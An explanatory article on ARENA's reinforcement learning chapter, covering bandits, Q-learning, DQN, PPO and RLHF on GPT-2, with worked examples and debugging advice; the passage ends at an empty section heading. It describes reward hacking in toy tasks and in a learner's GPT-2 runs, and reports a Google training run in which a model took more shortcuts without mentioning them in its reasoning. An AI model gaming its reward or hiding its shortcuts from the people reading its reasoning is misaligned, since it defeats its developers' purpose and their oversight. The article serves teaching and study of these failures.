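# ARENA's reinforcement learning chapter: building DQN, PPO and RLHF from scratch

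## What ARENA is and why it teaches reinforcement learning

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine learning bootcamp in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The course lasts four to five weeks, and its exercises are free online. Chapter 2 covers reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding what it does instead of showing it correct answers. Learners write the algorithms from scratch, starting with problems small enough to fit in a table and ending by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with the method companies use to fit chatbots to human preferences.

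### The bootcamp

The course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office in Shoreditch that houses Apollo Research and other safety organisations. ARENA's report on its seventh cohort (January and February 2026) lists James Hindmarch as programme lead, Joly Scriven as operations lead and David Quarel as head teaching assistant. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the material, was one of several assistants who took turns during the course. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, provides at least part of the money. It recommended a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). ARENA pays for participants' travel, housing and food but gives them no stipend.

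About 370 people applied for 30 places in ARENA's seventh cohort. Applicants fill in a form, sit a coding test and then have an interview. ARENA mainly looks for people with technical aptitude, especially in programming, who are likely to go into safety work rather than general AI development. It acknowledges that the skills it teaches are useful for both careers. This is true of reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to make their products more capable. The 29 people who attended the seventh cohort included seven software engineers, seven current or recent doctoral students and three people who already worked as AI safety researchers. ARENA does not regard itself as an entry-level programme. For its ninth cohort, it asks for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and it sends successful applicants about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises.

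On most days, participants work together in pairs on programming exercises. The exercises come with a short set of readings, and teaching assistants help pairs that get stuck. At the end of the day, everyone fills in a two-minute form, which includes a question about how the pairing went. An algorithm uses the answers to match people with the partners they work best with. Some weeks become more open-ended after the core exercises, and participants spend the last week on a project of their own, usually replicating a research paper.

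ARENA scheduled its seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts for 2026, with the eighth running from 25 May to 26 June and the ninth from 5 October to 6 November. A call for applicants to a tenth was out by 30 November, when *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (Zhang, 2026) linked to it. Many more people use the exercises than attend in London. Some study alone, and others join local groups such as AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free programme in which up to 12 people at a time work through ARENA's materials with an instructor on 14 Saturdays between November 2026 and March 2027.

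### Reward, return and reward hacking

When ARENA's participants reach chapter 2, most of the models they have trained learned from labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun* (Quarel, 2023), a set of ARENA lecture slides, starts by contrasting this kind of learning with reinforcement learning. With labelled data, developers can wait until a model performs well before they use it, and one prediction does not affect the next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in an interactive environment, and the only feedback is a number.

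When engineers train a robot vacuum cleaner by reward, the robot is the *agent*. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment: its position, battery charge and dirt sensor reading. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as turning left. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, such as one point for every gram of dust that enters the bin. The robot then observes its new state and acts again. MIT's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of course notes, describes the same cycle, which repeats for as long as the task lasts.

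The agent chooses its actions by a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training should improve the policy over the long run and not just for the next step, so the quantity to raise is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

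If γ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, with nothing after them, the return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Dust the robot collects three steps from now counts for less than dust it collects now.

Nobody knows the return in advance, so the algorithms estimate it. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A *Q-value* is the return it can expect after taking a particular action in that state. Suppose the robot is in the hallway, where turning into the kitchen has a Q-value of 13 and turning into the bedroom has a Q-value of 8. If its policy picks the kitchen 40% of the time and the bedroom 60%, the value of the hallway is 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 8 = 10. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which is +3 for the kitchen and −2 for the bedroom. The chapter's algorithms either estimate Q-values or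 shift the policy towards actions with a positive advantage.

The makers of the vacuum cleaner wanted a clean floor, but the reward counts dust entering the bin. A robot can keep collecting points by tipping out its bin and sucking up the same dust again, while the floor stays dirty. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The training algorithm has worked correctly, since the return went up. The fault is that the reward doesn't measure what the makers wanted, and a better algorithm may only find ways to exploit this faster.

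### From seven days to one week

ARENA was originally based on a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) run by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. O'Rourke and McDougall, who named these sources in their report on the second cohort of May and June 2023, also drew on feedback from the first ARENA. Like MLAB, the course emphasised exercises so that people would learn to use techniques as well as read about them.

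That 2023 course ran for six weeks and spent seven days on reinforcement learning. Participants went from basic theory and methods that store their estimates in a table to DQN, PPO and RLHF, the three methods the chapter is still organized around. Quarel was both a student and a teaching assistant. *Reinforcement Learning* (Quarel, 2023) lists his talks, which ran from the basics to DQN and a simple method of training a policy directly. He also wrote slides on PPO, but they went unused, and he warns readers not to trust them.

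Reviews of the chapter were less favourable than those of the interpretability chapter, which teaches people to work out what goes on inside a language model. The organisers attributed this largely to having tested the material less on users. Participants who had come to learn RLHF also complained that the ready-made libraries they used hid details they needed to understand the method. O'Rourke and McDougall agreed and planned to have people build more from scratch.

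The time available then shrank. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023), in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, announced a third cohort of four weeks for January 2024, and by the seventh cohort reinforcement learning had a single working week, 19 to 23 January 2026. There are four exercise sets, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, the reinforcement learning unit of another safety-training organisation, has resources under the same four headings:

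- **2.1, Intro to RL:** choosing between options with unknown payouts (the "bandit" problem), then small worlds whose values fit in a table.
- **2.2, Q-learning and DQN:** estimating Q-values, at first in a table and then with a neural network called a Deep Q-Network.
- **2.3, PPO:** Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains the policy directly and limits the gain from large changes in one update.
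- **2.4, RLHF:** reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a score learned from human preferences.

The emphasis has since moved further towards language models. For the ninth cohort, ARENA advertised the fundamentals of RL, policy gradients, PPO and RLHF, along with three topics that were not on its list for the seventh. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check whether an answer is right; GRPO is an algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt; and LoRA fine-tunes a large model with fewer resources by training a small number of added weights. DQN, which was on the seventh cohort's list, is no longer listed separately, though the fundamentals may still include it.

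### The reasons ARENA gives

ARENA says little in its public documents about why a safety course should teach reinforcement learning. In the call for the seventh cohort, it describes the chapter in one sentence, which says that participants will learn some fundamentals and run experiments in Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks, but not why. The calls for the next two cohorts repeat the sentence almost word for word.

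In the report on the seventh cohort, ARENA says the week aims to teach classical and deep RL methods, and how developers apply RLHF to language models as "the dominant alignment method used today". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The reasoning seems to be that anyone who wants to study or improve the behaviour of language models should know the procedure that produced it. That is a decent reason even, and perhaps especially, for someone who thinks RLHF works badly. But it justifies the last exercise set much better than the first two, because although learners go on to use PPO for RLHF, DQN isn't a step towards training a language model.

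McDougall justifies some of the RL sections only as theory for later material. One of his conditions for a good exercise set is that its topic should be an active area of research, but he exempts these sections, along with the opening chapter on neural networks. So on his account, learners should not expect to use these RL sections directly in safety research. To build a new set, he finds existing code, reproduces the main results in a notebook full of explanations to himself, and then cuts the notebook into exercises that each test one idea. Learners then have to work out what he had to understand to write the code. His examples of this process come from interpretability.

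Another reason is job preparation. O'Rourke and McDougall called the lack of hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". They argued that university courses lag far behind current practice and that learning alone is difficult. In their call for the third cohort, they described the mission as preparing people for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. On this view, writing algorithms is practice for the job, and reinforcement learning is one of several subjects to practise on.

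None of these reasons involves reward hacking, though an outsider might expect a safety course to lead with it. The 2023 report describes a related plan for the reading groups. While participants built RLHF, they would read about reward misspecification, which means giving a system a reward that fails to capture what its designers want, and about a proposal for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. The organisers evidently saw a connection, but they did not give it as a reason for teaching the chapter.

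### Whether reward hacking makes the case

Others can argue on ARENA's behalf that people who work on safety should build reward-based training themselves, because current AI models are trained by reward and systems trained this way find ways to score well without doing what their makers wanted. The argument holds only if such failures matter in the models that companies train now and writing the algorithms is a good way to learn to deal with them.

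There is good recent evidence on the first point. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces on its way to an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so it had not necessarily given up shortcuts.

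The vacuum cleaner shows how this can happen. The training penalized what the model wrote, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its text, whether or not it still took the shortcut. This is arguably worse than ordinary reward hacking, because developers read the model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and the training made that reasoning less informative. This was one run at one company, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But it comes from a leading developer's account of its own training, and it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

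The second point is much weaker. A person can understand what went wrong at Google without having written PPO, and there are other ways to teach it, such as the lecture on grading and reward hacking that Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026) scheduled for 8 October. The mistake also happened even though Google's engineers presumably know how to write these algorithms.

Hands-on work could plausibly make people better at finding the mistake. The Google error concerned where in training a penalty applied, and people who have put together a reward, a penalty and an update rule themselves have practised tracing which number the training is pushing up. The 2023 complaint about ready-made libraries also supports this, since those participants had run RLHF and still felt that they did not understand it well. But the complaint comes from a handful of people describing their own learning, without a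 comparison group that built everything by hand, and it concerns only RLHF. For someone who will go on to train language models, the argument supports writing RLHF and probably PPO, but gives little support to spending part of a five-day week on DQN. The case for DQN has to rest on McDougall's more modest claim that learners need the groundwork.

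## Bandits, DQN and PPO on small control tasks

Exercise sets 2.1 to 2.3 start with problems whose answers learners can calculate and end with ones where the main sign that their code works is a rising score. Mistakes become harder to find, because a faulty RL algorithm often runs without an error message and just learns badly. Much of the work is therefore checking the code. ARENA in 12 weeks, a self-paced course that assigns exercises from ARENA's notebooks, has its students confirm that each piece works on small problems before they train anything larger.

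### Bandits and gridworlds

A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines, called arms. Each arm pays out randomly around an unknown average, and the agent tries to find the best arm without wasting many pulls on the others. The agent's actions don't change its situation, so the problem has only one state.

The agent can keep a running average of what each arm has paid and update it after every pull:

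new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / n

Here n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. If an arm has averaged 3 over two pulls and then pays 6, the estimate rises to 3 + (6 − 3)/3 = 4. The course notes *Multi-armed bandit* explain that replacing 1/n with a fixed step size α gives recent rewards more weight. Q-learning also uses a fixed step size.

An agent that always pulls the arm with the highest estimate can get stuck. If every estimate starts at 0 and the first arm it pulls always gives a reward of 1, it will pull that arm forever, even if another arm gives 10. It has to balance *exploitation*, pulling the arm with the highest estimate, against *exploration*, trying other arms to improve their estimates. Quarel covers two remedies in his slides. An *epsilon-greedy* agent picks at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise pulls the arm with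 the highest estimate. The *upper confidence bound* method adds a bonus of c√(ln t / N) to each estimate, where t is the total number of pulls, N is the number of pulls of that arm and c is about 2. After 100 pulls, an arm with an average of 1.0 from 90 pulls scores about 1.45, and one with an average of 0.8 from 10 pulls scores about 2.16, so the agent pulls the second arm because its estimate is based on so few pulls.

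Gridworlds add states, so an action affects which choices come next. ARENA in 12 weeks' *Reinforcement learning foundations* starts with three squares in a line. From the middle, going left gives a reward of 1 at once, while going right gives nothing at first but a reward of 2 on the way back. The better choice switches from left to right as the discount factor γ rises past 0.5. Learners compute the value of a policy both by repeated approximation and by solving the equations exactly, and the results should agree to within a millionth. They then write *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to the best action in each state until the policy stops changing.

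They apply it to a grid of three rows and four columns, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the trap, and a penalty for each step that ends anywhere else. The agent moves in its chosen direction only 70% of the time. When the penalty is 0.04, the best policy takes a long route away from the trap. When the penalty is 1, the best policy passes right beside the trap, because avoiding extra steps matters more than avoiding the trap. The learner can see that changing one number in the reward produces a reckless agent even though the algorithm is correct.

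### Q-learning

Policy iteration needs the environment's rules. Q-learning does without them and learns from experience, one step at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its Q-value:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose Q(s,a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the best next action has a value of 5 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.35 to 2.35. If the episode had ended on that step, there would be no future reward and the target would be just 1. The estimate should then fall to 1.9, but code that ignored the end of the episode would still raise it to 2.35.

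Before writing any learning code, students check the loop between agent and environment. They run a random agent and another, called Cheater, that reads the environment's rules and follows the best policy. If Cheater doesn't earn more than the random agent on average, something is wrong with the loop or the way it counts rewards.

Exploration matters here for the same reason as with bandits. In a five-by-five grid, an agent with ε = 0 starts with every value tied at zero. The code breaks ties by choosing "up", so the agent walks into the top wall and pushes against it for all 100 episodes. With ε at 0.1 or 0.2, it finds a route to the goal and mostly keeps to it, but at 0.5 random moves keep taking it off the route.

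Learners also write SARSA, which replaces the best next value in the target with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the agent takes a random action worth −10, the target in the earlier example becomes −8 instead of 5.5, and the update lowers the estimate from 2 to 1. In CliffWalking, the shortest path across a grid runs along a cliff. In one run of 500 episodes, ARENA in 12 weeks found that Q-learning ended with the 13-step path along the edge and SARSA with a safer 17-step path. SARSA earned more during training because its estimates accounted for the agent's random missteps, but Q-learning's path is better once exploration stops.

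### DQN and CartPole

A table cannot hold a value for every situation in CartPole, which learners use for both DQN and PPO. The agent pushes a cart left or right every 20 milliseconds to keep a pole balanced on it. It receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The reward is 1 for every step. In the version Quarel describes, an episode ends when the cart moves 2.4 metres from the centre, the pole tilts 12 degrees, or 500 steps (ten seconds) have passed.

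DQN replaces the table with a neural network that takes the four numbers and gives a Q-value for each push. The target is the same as in Q-learning, and training reduces the squared difference between the target and the network's output. With a target of 5.5 and an output of 2, the squared difference is 12.25.

This simple substitution tends to fail for two reasons, which the lecture slides *3.1 DQN* trace to the data. First, successive steps of CartPole look almost the same, so a network that trains on them in order fits the last few seconds and may lose what it learned before. To address this, the algorithm stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it. Second, the target depends on the network itself, so each update also moves the number the network is trained to match. To hold the targets still, the algorithm computes them with a *target network*, a copy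 whose weights it refreshes only every so often.

DQN also needs an exploration schedule. Early Q-values are close to noise, so there is little point in following them, but later in training random pushes mostly knock the pole over. The code therefore starts with a high ε and lowers it. Settings vary, but the CartPole example in PyTorch Lightning's *reinforce learning DQN* lowers ε from 1.0 to 0.01 and keeps only 1,000 past steps in its buffer.

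ARENA in 12 weeks skips set 2.2 and goes from gridworlds to PPO. Its students learn tabular Q-learning but reach RLHF without writing a DQN.

### Probe environments

When a DQN agent drops the pole, the fault could be in the network, the buffer, the target, the discounting or the exploration schedule. The code could also be correct, and the agent may just need more training. In *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, tsvikas quotes Jones's complaint that simple control tasks give "at best" a "noisy indicator" of whether an algorithm works. Jones's alternative is the *probe environment*, a task so small that the right answer is obvious and only one or two parts of the code could cause a wrong one.

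ARENA's PPO set has five probes. The five in AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, the documentation of an RL software library, show how such a series narrows down a bug:

| What the agent must learn | What failure points to |
|---|---|
| Its only observation has a value of 1 | The value network's loss |
| The reward depends on the observation | The value network's learning |
| A delayed reward is worth less | Discounting |
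| The reward depends on the action | The policy's loss or updates |
| The right action depends on the observation | The whole algorithm, batching or settings |

If γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 is delayed by one step, the first observation should have a value of 0.99. A value of 1 means the code has ignored the discount, and a value of 0 means it isn't passing value back from the later step. A learner who has passed the first two probes can look for the bug in the code that handles discounting or passes value back.

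Probes are good at finding gross errors, but much worse at finding errors that only appear in long episodes. They can also have loopholes. In one of AgileRL's probes for language models, the model earns its reward if the correct digit, which is always 1, 2 or 3, appears anywhere in its answer, so a model that always wrote "123" would always earn the reward. AgileRL's accompanying scripts sometimes evaluate the model by exact match, which would expose this.

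### PPO: actor, critic and rollout

PPO trains the policy directly. On CartPole, one network (the *actor*) turns the four numbers that describe the state into probabilities of pushing left or right. A second network (the *critic*) estimates the value of the state.

The reward comes from a simulator, and the code cannot differentiate through the simulator to find how each of the actor's weights should change. Quarel derives a gradient that doesn't require this. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the actor's weights. The resulting update raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it.

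That rule is noisy because it credits every push in a 200-step episode with the rewards that came after it, so bad pushes are reinforced along with good ones. Subtracting the critic's estimate of the state's value from the return gives the advantage, so the update depends on whether an action did better than expected. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient on average.

PPO collects data in *rollouts*, batches of steps taken with the current policy. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives the example of two copies of a game running for 100 steps each. PPO learns from those 200 steps, discards them and continues both games from step 101. DQN can reuse old steps because its target doesn't depend on the policy that collected them, but PPO needs data from a recent policy. A common mistake is to train on one whole episode at a time, which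 can work on CartPole but uses far too much memory in a game that lasts 100,000 steps. Another is to draw small batches at random from the rollout, which can leave some steps unused, instead of shuffling the rollout and going through every step.

*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) decides how much credit an action gets for later events. It starts from the critic's one-step error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and works backwards:

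advantage now = δ + γλ × advantage at the next step

ARENA in 12 weeks' *PPO and RLHF* has an example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. The first step gives no reward and moves from a state valued at 0.2 to one valued at 0.4, so δ is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. The second step gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so its δ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The first action's advantage is therefore 0.16 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.592. With λ = 0 it would be 0.16, which relies entirely on the critic's estimate for the second state. With λ = 1 it would be 0.7, which uses the actual reward but includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Values of λ near 0.95 are a common compromise.

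### The clip

PPO makes several updates from each rollout, and after the first one the policy no longer matches the policy that collected the data. The *probability ratio* measures the change: it is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. Multiplying the ratio by the advantage gives a quantity to maximize, but with a positive advantage this rewards making the action ever more likely on the strength of one noisy batch. PPO therefore also computes the product with the ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and uses the smaller of the two results. (This ε has nothing to do with exploration.) At ε = 0.2:

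| Probability ratio | Result if advantage is +1 | Result if advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |

A good action whose ratio has reached 1.5 contributes only 1.2 to the objective, the same as at a ratio of 1.2, so raising the ratio further gains nothing. A bad action that has become more likely still contributes the full −1.5, so making it less likely improves the objective. The policy can still move outside the range because updates for other actions change the same network.

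The last two terms of the objective are the value loss and the entropy bonus. The *value loss* trains the critic by penalizing the squared difference between its estimate and the return computed from the rollout. The *entropy bonus* rewards the actor for spreading probability across actions. A 50–50 choice between two pushes has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 choice has 0.06, so the bonus makes the policy slower to settle on one action before it has tried the other enough.

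In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. One task, in which a two-legged "half cheetah" learns to run, made the second average negative. Penalizing changes in the policy instead gave an average of 0.74 at best. Limiting the update clearly helps, but the advantage of clipping over other limits is smaller.

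Even that may owe a lot to programming details. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, an earlier method that puts a firm limit on how far each update can move the policy. It found that most of PPO's gain in reward came from additions in the code that PPO's inventors had treated as secondary or not described. Scores for OpenAI's own PPO code on the Atari game Breakout range from 114 to 409 depending on the revision, according to figures from the ICLR Blog Track. This is a good argument for writing PPO by hand, since the formula leaves out most of what makes it work. It also means that a learner can implement the formula correctly and still get a poor agent.

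*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from PPO's clipped objective, though it proposes an alternative to clipping for training language models.

### Why the time limit is not a fall

An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps has reached the time limit and the best possible score. Older versions of Gym reported both the time limit and a fall as "done", so code could easily confuse them. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, reports the time limit as *truncated* and a fall as *terminated*.

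Treating the 500-step time limit as a fall penalizes the agent for keeping the pole up. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted return for a pole that never falls is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Suppose the critic has learned this value. At step 500 the pole is still upright, so the one-step error should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the code treats the limit as a fall, it sets the future value to zero and gets 1 − 100 = −99. GAE then carries this error back to earlier steps, and training makes the pushes that kept the pole up less likely.

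OpenAI's official PPO code makes this mistake. The ICLR Blog Track post deliberately keeps it to reproduce OpenAI's results, though it says the correct treatment makes more sense. The code still performs well on Atari and robotics tasks, so the mistake doesn't always ruin performance. It should matter more on CartPole, where a good agent reaches the limit in every episode.

### Rewriting the reward

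Once PPO works on ordinary CartPole, learners try *reward shaping*, which means adding to or replacing the reward to give the agent more useful guidance. The standard reward is 1 whether the pole is upright or about to fall, so a learner might instead use 1 − (tilt / 12°). A tilt of 3 degrees then gives a reward of 0.75, and the agent gets feedback before it fails.

A slight change to this can teach the agent to drop the pole. Suppose the learner penalizes the agent for tilt and gives it no reward for staying up. If the average penalty is 0.1 per step, balancing for 500 steps gives a total penalty of 50, while dropping the pole after ten steps gives about 1, so the best policy is to drop it at once. The same effect occurs in the gridworld with large step penalties, but here the learner has probably introduced it by accident.

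Quarel's slides include a harder variant called SpinnyPole, in which the agent should spin the pole as fast as possible without leaving the track. The slide gives the reward as three question marks. Rewarding angular speed seems natural, but if speed counts equally in both directions, an agent can also earn reward by shaking the pole back and forth. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends watching the agent because learning curves don't reveal this kind of exploit.

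This exercise comes closer to reward hacking than anything else in the first three sets. Learners choose what to reward and then see what behavior results. ARENA in 12 weeks tells its students to stop just before this exercise.

The rest of set 2.3 extends PPO to Atari games, where the agent sees images of the screen, and to MuJoCo, a physics simulator where it controls robot joints with continuous forces. Success on CartPole is weak evidence that code will work in these environments. ICLR Blog Track opens with a fictional student who quickly gets PPO working on CartPole and then struggles with Atari and MuJoCo. Outside the course, an interpretability project described in the Alignment Forum post *decision transformer interpretability* used a PPO implementation from ARENA coursework to generate its model's training data.

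## RLHF on GPT-2 and how reward hacking appears

In exercise set 2.4, learners take the PPO code they wrote for CartPole and use it to train GPT-2. Most of the algorithm stays the same, but they have to decide what counts as a state, an action and a reward when the agent is a language model. Reward hacking becomes much easier to see, because learners can read what the model writes.

### Text as a control task

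GPT-2 writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the code picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is already a policy, and ARENA in 12 weeks matches the rest of the control task to it:

| | CartPole | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Four numbers | The prompt and the tokens so far |
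| Action | A push left or right | The next token |
| Episode | Until the pole falls or time runs out | One completion |
| Reward | 1 at every step | One score for the finished text |

The next state is just the old text with one more token on the end, so there is no physics to simulate. The reward, which a simulator would also supply, comes instead from whatever scores the text. Lambert makes the same comparison between a reward model and an RL environment in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

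The late reward makes learning harder. If a 50-token completion gets a poor score, the score doesn't show which tokens caused it.

### Value head, samples and advantages

On CartPole, PPO's critic can be a separate network, but a second network that can process text would take a lot of memory and compute. Learners instead attach a *value head* to GPT-2. This small network takes the model's internal state at each position, just before GPT-2 turns that state into token probabilities, and outputs one number. In the smallest GPT-2, it expands the state from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them to one. This adds about 2.4 million weights to the model's 124 million, so the actor and critic share almost all their weights.

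The next step is to write a function that samples a batch of completions from one prompt, such as "This movie was really". If all completions have the same length, every episode ends at the same step and the time-limit problem from CartPole doesn't arise.

GPT-2's output at each position predicts the next token, so a token's probability and value are found one position to its left. It is easy to read them from the token's own position by mistake, and the model then trains on the wrong numbers.

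The learner then scores the completions and normalizes the rewards by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the reward is the number of full stops and four completions contain 1, 1, 3 and 3, the normalized rewards are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Counts of 9, 9, 11 and 11 would give the same result. Normalization keeps the size of the updates steady, but it also means that as long as the completions differ, those with more full stops than the average get a positive reward, however many the model already produces.

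To spread the final reward over the tokens, the code compares each value estimate with the next one. Suppose the value head gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 just before three successive tokens, and the finished text then gets a reward of 1:

| Token | Value before | Next value or reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The first token raised the critic's forecast, so the update makes that token more likely. The second lowered it slightly. Only the third token's advantage uses the actual reward. The three advantages add up to 0.8, the reward minus the first forecast.

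This is GAE with γ = 1 and λ = 0. With λ = 1, the advantages would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so the second token would get credit for the good ending. The one-step version relies on the critic instead, and the value head starts with random weights. Early in training, only the last token's advantage contains information about the reward, and that information reaches earlier positions only as the critic learns.

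### The KL penalty

Nothing so far keeps the model writing English. PPO's clip compares the model only with the version that produced the latest rollout, and that version changes every time, so the model can still move a long way in small steps. The learner therefore keeps a frozen copy of the original GPT-2 and adds a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from the copy's.

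At each position, the code calculates

KL = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where p is the current model's probability for token x, q is the frozen copy's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. ARENA in 12 weeks gives an example with only two tokens. If the copy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the current model's are 0.5 and 0.5, the KL is 0.22. If they agree, it is 0.

The order of p and q matters. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 adds 0.5 × ln 500 = 3.1 to the sum, while one whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 changes it by only −0.006. So the penalty applies mainly to producing text that the original GPT-2 would hardly ever have written, and much less to dropping text it used to write.

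The code multiplies the average KL by a coefficient and subtracts the result from PPO's objective. The training loop alternates between rollouts and updates, as it does on CartPole, but each rollout is a batch of scored completions, and the code also stores the frozen copy's outputs to compute the KL.

### Full stops and film reviews

The first reward is the number of full stops in the generated text. It is a good test because anyone can check it by eye and nobody would want a model that maximizes it. According to ARENA in 12 weeks, without the KL penalty the model produces abbreviations such as "U.S.", version numbers such as "Python 2.7.12" and ever shorter sentences, until the text no longer reads like language. With the penalty, the model can produce more full stops and still sound like GPT-2.

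ARENA in 12 weeks makes comparing the two runs an optional exercise and tells students to use the same prompts, random seed and number of updates in both. It also has them display the generated text next to the reward and the KL, because an exploit may not be visible in the learning curve, as on CartPole.

The second reward comes from a classifier that reads a film review and estimates the probability that it is positive. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* logs an earlier, similar experiment in which GPT-2 gets the first few words of a review and has to finish it favourably.

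The classifier's reward is closer to what a developer might want than the full-stop count, and it fails in a less obvious way. The full-stop counter always counts correctly, so its only fault is that it counts the wrong thing. The classifier can also give wrong scores, because it is a trained model. It learned from reviews that people wrote, so its score for a jumble of praise words is a guess about text unlike anything in its training data. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective keeps GPT-2 from producing such text.

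### One learner's runs

In August 2025, a learner inspired by ARENA's materials published results from more than 50 training runs on a harder version of this task. The prompt was "This movie was really" and the reward was the classifier's probability that the review was *negative*. GPT-2 tends to complete this prompt positively. Before RLHF, its completions averaged about 0.2 on this reward and about 0.8 on the reward for positive reviews.

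The strength of the KL penalty made a large difference:

| KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Average reward rose by about 0.10 in 200 phases |
| 1.0 | Average reward rose by about 0.65 in 200 phases |
| 0.75 | Run stopped for high reward after 147 phases |
| 0.5 | Run stopped for high reward after 90 phases |

The learner also changed the entropy bonus and the clip range between some of these runs, so the coefficient may not be the only cause. But the pattern makes sense, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further from GPT-2 and find high-scoring text sooner.

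The text got worse at the two lowest coefficient settings. High-scoring completions repeated "bad", "awful", "terrible" and "horrible", and one that scored 0.974 contained both "I hate this movie" and "I love it". A completion from the run with a coefficient of 1.0 complained at some length that the film was rushed. It reads much more like a review but scored only 0.835.

The learner called this reward hacking, and I think that's right, though the evidence is thin. It consists of a few completions selected by score, with no count of how often words repeat across a batch. The word "awful" is also normal in a negative review. The best evidence is that the classifier ranked the muddled text above the specific complaint.

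Smaller updates made the completions sound more natural. With a coefficient of 0.8, half the previous limit on gradient size and learning rates 20% lower, completions could still score above 0.99. Halving the gradient limit also increased the KL penalty, which surprised the learner. This can happen because the KL measures distance from GPT-2, not the quality of the writing, so a model that writes decent negative reviews can be further from GPT-2 than one that writes bad ones.

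The learner also tried a controller that raises the coefficient when the KL is above a target and lowers it when below. The coefficient fell to 0.76 by phase 46 and then climbed. Between phases 61 and 79 the average reward dropped, ending at 0.49, as positive reviews came back and some completions that started hostile turned friendly after a sentence or two. The controller managed the KL better but didn't solve the problem. At the end of the project, the learner concluded that the text still wasn't as coherent as real reviews and that the model wasn't consistently negative.

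A comparison of four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights, is harder to interpret. The larger models wrote more fluently but earned less reward. The learner attributed this to larger models exploiting the reward more, but exploitation should raise the score. A more likely explanation is that all four models used the same settings, and the learner thought the larger ones needed different settings.

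### Why some runs collapsed

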